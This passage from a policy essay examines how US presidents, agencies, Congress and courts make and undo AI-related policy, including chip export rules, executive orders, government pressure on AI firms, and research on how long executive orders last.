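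This pressure is often lawful, since presidents may criticize and persuade. The Supreme Court considered when persuasion becomes coercion in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. According to the NRA's complaint, she told executives at Lloyd's in 2018 that she would go easy on unrelated insurance violations if they stopped insuring gun groups.

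The Court held that Vullo was "free to criticize the NRA" but could not threaten companies she regulated to suppress its advocacy (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2024). Judges can consider an official's wording and tone, her power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. The justices were unanimous and sent the case back for further proceedings, CBS News reported. They had assumed the NRA's account was true, as courts do at that early stage. In 2025 the appeals court held that Vullo was immune from paying damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018, so the NRA got no money despite establishing an important principle.

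Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic resembles the conduct the NRA alleged in *Vullo*, because he used contractors' need for Pentagon business to isolate a company whose speech had angered him. But *Vullo* protects only speech, so a developer whom officials pressed to delay a risky model would first have to persuade a judge that releasing the model is a form of expression, which is far from settled.

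People affected only indirectly by government pressure have a harder time suing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), decided four weeks after *Vullo*, two states and five social media users claimed that Biden's officials had pushed platforms to delete posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held, six to three, that they lacked standing. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had often done so before the government contacted them. The plaintiffs could not show that officials had caused particular deletions or would probably cause more. The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech* observed before the *Murthy* ruling that the NRA did not have this problem, because its former insurers were still refusing to deal with it.

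Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the pressure in *Murthy* was subtler than Vullo's but no less coercive, and that at least one user had shown she was harmed. He had a point, since under the ruling, officials benefit from applying pressure quietly and through many conversations. The ruling would make it much harder for cryptographers to challenge the NSA's request that OpenAI and Anthropic pause their research. The labs had their own reasons to keep their findings secret, so an outsider could hardly prove that the request made the difference. The labs could bring a better case, but they may be reluctant to because they have to keep working with the government.

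### What each instrument tells a company in advance

A company can learn from a post what the president wants, but rarely who is covered, what the exceptions are or what happens to someone who disobeys. Trump's post on the H200 gave a percentage and mentioned approved customers. Nvidia learned only five weeks later, from BIS's rule, that its shipments of the chips to China could not exceed half its shipments to American customers.

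An executive order is more useful than a presidential statement because it names officials, sets dates and cites legal authority, so a lawyer can start checking whether the president has the power he claims. The details still tend to come later, and agencies miss deadlines, as Commerce did with its list of state AI laws. Orders also differ in how much they disclose, since Biden's had a public threshold and the one under Trump's 2026 order is classified.

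A proposed rule usually gives companies the best warning. BIS's 2024 reporting proposal listed the threshold, the schedule and the agency's cost estimate, and developers could dispute all of them before anything took effect. But agencies can skip this step where AI policy moves fastest, as BIS did with its H200 and remote-access rules.

A bill is public while Congress debates it, and lawmakers often give companies time to prepare, such as the year they gave platforms to set up a removal process. But companies still have to guess what unclear wording means and whether anyone will enforce the law. Apple and Google relied for a year on the government's word that it would not collect penalties the TikTok law plainly imposed.

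People who rely on a policy sometimes have a legal right to have that reliance considered before an agency ends it. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court stopped the first Trump administration from ending a program for immigrants who had arrived as children, because the department had not weighed how far people had come to rely on it. The program rested only on a memorandum. This protection is modest, because an agency can consider such interests and still end the policy. It also comes from the APA, so it doesn't bind the president and would not help a chip exporter.

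### What uncertainty costs

*Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) measures policy uncertainty with an index of how often ten American newspapers used words about the economy, policy and uncertainty in the same article. It estimates that a rise in the index as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 is usually followed by a fall of about 6 percent in investment and 0.35 percent in employment.

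Gulen and Ion (2016) compared the same index with the spending of individual public companies in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*. When uncertainty doubled, companies' quarterly investment rates fell by about 8.7 percent of their average. The drop was larger for companies whose investments are hard to reverse, which fits the theory that managers wait when a mistake would be expensive. Data centers and chip orders are also hard to reverse.

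Neither study proves that uncertainty caused the whole decline, because governments also tend to become unpredictable when the economy is already in trouble. The index doesn't show that formal law is safer either, since it counts articles about Congress as well as the White House and jumped during the 2011 legislative fight over the debt ceiling.

*Threats to Central Bank Independence* (Bianchi, Kind and Kung, 2019) examined trading in the minutes around tweets in which Trump demanded lower interest rates. After each tweet, the rates traders expected fell by about 0.3 basis points on average, for a total of roughly ten basis points (0.1 percentage points). The effect was small, but traders thought his words might matter even though he had no legal power to set rates. *Under His Thumb* (Brans and Scholtens, 2020) found that companies lost market value after tweets that strongly attacked them,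 while praise had no significant effect.

These studies cover short periods, and none concerns AI policy. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge after the sudden license requirement for its H20 chip is a better guide to how large losses can be, but it is only one case, and it resulted from a lawful and binding notice.

### The case for executive flexibility

Roberts began his opinion in *Slaughter* with Alexander Hamilton's 1788 argument that a single executive can act with "activity, secrecy, and dispatch", while a group is slower and hides who is at fault. Each part of this argument applies to AI. Acting quickly keeps buyers from stockpiling chips before new export controls take effect. If officials had to debate a pause in cryptography research publicly, they would show every hostile government where to look.

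The technology also changes faster than Congress legislates. A president can revise a computing threshold like the one in Biden's order in a day, while Congress has yet to pass a safety law for frontier models. Without executive action, some risks may go unaddressed.

Elena Kagan made the best-known argument from accountability in *Presidential Administration* (2001), which she wrote as a law professor after working in Bill Clinton's White House. She described how Clinton sent agencies formal directives and presented their work to the public as his own. She argued that this practice made government more transparent and responsive, because voters know who the president is and can judge the results, which they cannot do with an unknown official. She also thought presidents could make a slow bureaucracy act faster.

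In *Slaughter*, Roberts cited Kagan's article for her observation that an agency shielded from the president tends to fall under the influence of Congress. Kagan, now a justice, joined the dissent. That did not contradict her article, which was mainly about how to read statutes that are silent on presidential control, and in which she accepted that Congress could shield an agency.

Sotomayor wrote in the dissent that accountability is only one of the Constitution's values, alongside stability and impartial administration, and that Congress should decide how to balance them. She warned that a president could use agencies against enemies and in favor of allies. *A President Unbound*, an article in the *California Law Review*, likewise predicts that the ruling will bring "greater unchecked power for the President".

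The critics' strongest argument is that secrecy undermines accountability. Voters cannot judge a testing framework they have not read, or a research pause they learn about weeks later from a newspaper. They also get only one vote every four years on everything a president does, and a second-term president will not face them again. Kagan's account does not fit posts well either, because many of Clinton's directives told an agency to propose a rule, which then went through public comment. Clinton could therefore take responsibility for the policy without skipping the procedure.

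The need for speed is a better argument for acting without Congress, but a president can act quickly under powers Congress has already granted. Through ECRA, Congress gave the executive power to change chip controls within days, and it could do the same for dangerous models. The main drawback is that such power is hard to take back, because a president can veto the repeal, as Sotomayor noted, and Congress would then need two thirds of each house to override the veto.

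Flexibility is probably much more valuable when officials must respond to a newly discovered weakness in encryption than when they want to punish one named company. Trump gave some agencies six months to stop using Claude, which was plenty of time to tell Anthropic what it had done wrong and hear its answer.

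## What survives a change of president

Trump revoked Biden's AI order with one signature, along with 77 other orders and memoranda. His administration needed 18 months to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule after announcing that it would. He could not repeal the TikTok law, so he told officials not to enforce it.

A president can replace a post or an order with a new one without giving reasons. OMB can replace its memoranda almost as easily. Congress can also cancel an order that rests on power it delegated, as the Congressional Research Service notes. But the president who signed the order can veto the bill, so Congress may have to wait for a new president. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered the government to set up a fetal tissue bank, and the next year Congress nullified the order with a bill signed by his successor, Bill Clinton. Matsui's bill to repeal Trump's order on state AI laws would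 probably have to wait too. Agencies usually have to make a new rule to undo an old one, and only Congress can repeal a statute.

### How long executive orders last

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, examined the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis to estimate how long orders last and what shortens that time. According to Foster's later summary, she found that an order lasts longer if it rests on strong statutory authority and if the current president's views are close to those of the president who signed it. Orders from periods of divided government also last longer, perhaps because presidents write more moderate orders when they face a hostile Congress.

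Most orders are never revoked. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, extended Thrower's data to January 2021, for a total of about 6,500 orders. They found that presidents had never formally revoked 74 percent of the non-ceremonial ones. But *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript that also counts smaller changes, reports that presidents later changed half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31 percent, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent, with some orders in more than one group.

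A change of party matters less than people might expect. On average, an executive order had an 11 percent chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term, and the chance rose by about 4.5 percentage points if the new president came from the other party. Presidents from the signer's own party made most of the revocations, and in 29 percent of cases the president who revoked an order had also signed it. Many revocations just remove orders that are no longer in use. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's data, and his White House called them "obsolete or inactive".

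The findings on what predicts survival are less reliable than these counts. When Lowande and Poznansky reran Thrower's analysis, they found she had attributed 65 revocations to the wrong president. Correcting the data changed little, but most of the results could switch direction depending on which other variables the analysis included. The most robust result was that presidents revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with.

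The history may also understate the risk today. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year. Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's when he took office in 2017. In 2025, Trump revoked several times as many of Biden's directives in one day. Biden had signed the AI order while Republicans controlled the House, which should have helped it last if Thrower's pattern holds. One order can't disprove the pattern, but a developer planning around the next order should probably not rely on the 74 percent.

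An order can also stay in force but have little effect. Lawrence and colleagues found that agencies neglected the two AI orders from Trump's first term, which Biden never revoked.

### Results that a successor cannot take back

Lowande and Poznansky explain an order's survival by what it does. They separated orders that release, move, alter or assign government property or staff from orders that set rules or ask for recommendations. A new president can cancel a task force, but cannot easily get back land the government has sold or make published information secret again. Presidents had revoked 21 percent of orders of the first kind and 30 percent of the rest. Orders of the first kind were a majority until the early 1950s and have made up about a fifth since Reagan took office.

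Biden's AI order was mostly easy to reverse, since he mainly asked for reports, guidance and proposed rules. Chip exports are the best AI example of a lasting result. BIS can suspend or revoke an export license without notice, and in 2024 it revoked some licenses that had let Intel and Qualcomm supply the Chinese company Huawei. But a future president who thinks Trump was wrong to allow H200 sales to China cannot recover the chips Nvidia has already delivered there.

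Foster offers a political explanation, arguing that a policy survives if it makes its supporters stronger. Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors not to spend resources on cannabis businesses that were legal under state law, and an industry grew up under that policy. Trump's first Attorney General, Jeff Sessions, withdrew the instructions in January 2018, but two years later federal enforcement had not visibly resumed. By contrast, presidents have repeatedly reversed each other on whether foreign aid may go to groups that provide or promote abortion.

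A statute's durability may come partly from its supporters, and not only from the difficulty of repealing it, as is usually claimed. Groups powerful enough to get a statute passed can also defend it later. TikTok's year of reprieve fits this account, because its 170 million users were a stronger constituency than the lawmakers who had voted for the ban. The National AI Research Resource fits less clearly, because academics wanted to keep their computing power but the new administration wanted the program too.

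### Why an agency has to explain a reversal

An agency that repeals a rule has to justify the repeal much as it had to justify the rule. In 1977 the Carter administration required carmakers to start installing airbags or automatic seatbelts in the early 1980s. The Reagan administration rescinded the requirement in 1981. It reasoned that most manufacturers would choose automatic belts, that drivers would detach them, and that the rule might therefore save few lives. Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled for them. All nine justices agreed that the traffic safety agency had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered requiring airbags alone.

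Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, wrote that an election is "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reconsider the costs and benefits of its rules. Under the majority's approach, a new administration can change its priorities, but it still has to look at the evidence and the obvious alternatives.

The Court made reversals somewhat easier in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission had started to treat a single swear word on television as a possible violation, after years of overlooking isolated ones. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a 5–4 majority, held that an agency changing its policy must admit the change, stay within its statute and give good reasons, but need not prove the new policy better than the old one. It must explain the change in more detail if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily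 on the old policy.

That exception for reliance helped decide *Regents*, the 2020 case about immigrants who had arrived as children. The Homeland Security Department had also failed to consider protecting these immigrants from deportation while ending their work permits and other benefits. The department gave further reasons nine months after its decision, but Chief Justice Roberts refused to consider them because an agency has to defend the reasons it gave at the time. The department could try again with a better explanation, but nearly three years had passed since its first attempt, and Trump left office seven months after the ruling.

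The duty to give reasons therefore often delays repeal, and in a four-year term a delay can matter as much as a prohibition. For example, officials who want to repeal the health department's rule on predictive software in medical records must respond to public comments and may then have to defend the repeal in court.

The APA gives chip exporters almost no protection, because Congress exempted export controls from ordinary review under it. BIS could have rescinded the Diffusion Rule the week after Trump's inauguration with hardly any explanation. It sent a final rule rescinding it to the White House's regulatory reviewers on February 26, 2026, and withdrew the submission about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The rule that rescinded the Diffusion Rule came out that November. Neither comments nor courts caused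 this delay, so the administration presumably had not decided what should replace the Diffusion Rule.

### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a faster way to remove recent agency rules. An agency must send each new rule to both houses, which have about 60 working days to pass a resolution disapproving it. A simple majority is enough in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. The president can veto the resolution, so Congress rarely succeeds while the administration that made the rule is still in office. But if an agency issues a rule in the last months of a term, the next Congress gets a new period to act on it, and a new president may be willing to sign the resolution.

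A rule disapproved under the Congressional Review Act loses all force, and, as Pillsbury notes, the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a law allowing it. In 2001 Congress disapproved a Clinton rule on workplace injuries from repetitive motion, and the government has not issued a comparable one since. That was the only successful use of the Act until 2017, when Congress and Trump began using it, 16 times in two years.

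Nobody is sure how different a new rule has to be from one Congress has disapproved. In 2017, Congress disapproved a Securities and Exchange Commission rule requiring oil and mining companies to disclose their payments to foreign governments. Another statute still required the Commission to have such a rule, so it issued a weaker one in 2020.

Biden's administration published the Diffusion Rule five days before he left office, so the new Republican Congress could easily have overturned it with a resolution of disapproval. That would have ended the rule within months and removed the uncertainty that exporters faced until November 2026. It might also have prevented BIS from keeping the parts it wanted. According to Morrison Foerster, those included the rule's worldwide reach over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Because BIS rescinded the rest itself, a future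 president can bring back the country ceilings through another interim final rule. If Congress had disapproved the rule, that president would have needed its authorization to restore them.

The Congressional Review Act covers agencies but not presidents. When GAO decided that the May 2025 press release was a rule, it stressed that Commerce had used its own statutory power and had not been "a mere conduit for presidential action". Congress would therefore need to pass an ordinary bill to cancel an executive order or a presidential post.

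Even a clear violation of the Act may have no consequences. GAO also found that NTIA should have submitted its 2025 changes to the broadband program. In Broadband Breakfast's *New BEAD Rules Subject to Congressional Review, GAO Finds*, a former head of Kansas's broadband office doubted that anyone could do anything about it, because the program was "basically done and dusted" under the new terms.

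The Democratic Congress that takes office in January 2027 can pass a resolution against BIS's latest chip rule, but Trump can veto it. His agencies face a larger risk at the end of his term, so they would be wise to finish any AI rule they care about by roughly the summer of 2028.

### Old statutes after *Loper Bright*

For 40 years after the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A new administration could therefore often change the rules by reading the same words differently. The Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), where Chief Justice Roberts wrote that judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves.

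Rules on AI are especially vulnerable to legal challenge because so many of them depend on laws that Congress wrote before frontier models existed. To defend its proposed reporting rule, for instance, BIS would have had to show that its reading of the 1950 Defense Production Act was the best one, not just a reasonable one. Another 2024 decision, *Corner Post*, gives a company six years to sue from the time a rule first injures it, so a start-up founded in 2030 could challenge a rule from the 2020s.

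But *Loper Bright* can also end a cycle of reversals. The FCC adopted net neutrality rules for internet providers in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that the statute did not allow the rules, and cited *Loper Bright* in declining to defer to the commission. A later FCC cannot simply reverse the policy again, because the court has decided what the statute means. This gives companies more stability, even if they don't always get the policy they wanted.

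Congress can still leave choices to an agency if the law says so. A law telling the Commerce Department to set and update a computing threshold would be much more likely to hold up in court than a general instruction to promote trustworthy AI.

### What lasts without a federal statute

An office can outlive the policy that led to it, as the AI Safety Institute did under its new name, but this protection is weak. Lowande and Poznansky cited the Environmental Protection Agency's environmental justice office as a durable one because it had survived two presidents who opposed its work. About a year after they published, Trump revoked the order behind that work, and the agency then moved to close its environmental justice offices. An office can also survive with almost no staff, like the Pentagon's AI oversight office.

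Technical standards seem to last longer, because other people copy them. The threshold of 10^26 operations disappeared from federal policy when Trump revoked Biden's order and BIS removed the control on model weights, but it is still in force in California because legislators there used the same number in SB 53.

A signed contract does not lapse with the order that led to it. If the next president revokes Trump's order on "woke AI", vendors that accepted its two principles will remain bound until the contracting agencies change the contracts or the contracts end. The government is less bound, because federal contracts normally let it cancel for its own convenience. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon did little to protect the company.

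Companies also continue practices that benefit them. OpenAI and Anthropic kept testing models with CAISI after Trump revoked Biden's order, probably because they found the government's expertise useful and wanted good relations with it. Some contractors may also keep avoiding Claude out of habit, despite the judgment that Hegseth's ban was unlawful.

State law is the strongest of these protections. No president can repeal California's SB 53, and a new governor could not repeal it without the legislature. Congress could still preempt it, and states can change their laws, as Colorado did.

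### How long the AI policies lasted

| Instrument | Made | Undone or changed | How | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order | October 30, 2023 | January 20, 2025 | Another executive order | Finished guidance, the AI Safety Institute, the research computing pilot |
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | June 2025 | The Commerce Secretary renamed it and changed its focus | Its role as a tester and its agreements with developers |
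| Presumption against H200-class sales to China | November 2023 | January 15, 2026 | A BIS rule, without public comment | The license requirement |
| OMB memorandum M-24-10 | March 2024 | April 3, 2025 | A new OMB memorandum | Testing before use, human review and appeal |
| TikTok law | April 2024 | January 2025, in practice | Presidential orders not to enforce it | The statute and, a year late, a sale |
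| Colorado's AI law | May 2024 | By July 2026 | The state revised it | A revised law |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 15, 2025 | May 13, 2025, in practice; November 19, 2026, in law | A press release, then a BIS rule | Older controls on China and a few newer provisions |
| H20 license requirement for Nvidia | April 9, 2025 | August 2025 | BIS began to grant licenses | The requirement itself |
| Trade restrictions on blacklisted firms' affiliates | September 2025 | November 10, 2025 | A one-year suspension in the Federal Register | The text of the rule |
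| Trump's post on Anthropic | February 27, 2026 | March 26, 2026 | A court order, made permanent in August | The Pentagon's separate exclusion |

The shortest-lived policies in the table changed under the president who introduced them. The second Trump administration started licensing the H20 four months after restricting it, and suspended the rule on affiliates after about six weeks. Trump also later adopted a version of Biden's goal. He ended compulsory reports on frontier models in January 2025, but 17 months later he was asking developers for early access to the models.

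A policy's legal form was a poor guide to how long it lasted. Biden's order was in force for almost 15 months, while BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, a formal regulation, after four months. Export rules are unusually quick to change because Congress removed the procedures that slow down other agencies.

### Is easy reversal a good thing?

There is a democratic case for policies that a new president can undo. As Lowande and Poznansky describe it, voters can see who is responsible for an order, replace that person and expect a quick change. Foster similarly argues that acting without Congress can be responsive to voters as long as the next president is free to change the policy.

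AI adds a practical reason to keep rules easy to change. In 2024 BIS thought that hardly any existing model exceeded 10^26 operations, and a threshold based on training compute alone may miss models that become dangerous in other ways. Officials who learn that a test is useless, or that a chip matters less than they thought, should be able to change the rules, whereas a mistake in a statute could remain for decades.

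The weakness of this argument is that presidents often reverse policies for reasons unrelated to new evidence. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day, before his advisers had reviewed what agencies had done under it. The best-supported finding in the research on executive orders also concerns disagreement between presidents. Dropping a policy quickly also does not produce a better one. After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters waited a year for the agency to confirm which older duty still applied. A new rule cannot undo the illicit sales that FDD suspects firms made in the meantime.

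Formal law can also allow for change. SB 53 requires a California agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, so the threshold can change while the duty to publish a safety framework stays in place. The requirement to give reasons is also a small obstacle when the facts have changed, because an agency can cite the new facts. Meeting it takes months, which is a serious drawback in an emergency, but an agency with good cause can act first and take comments afterwards.
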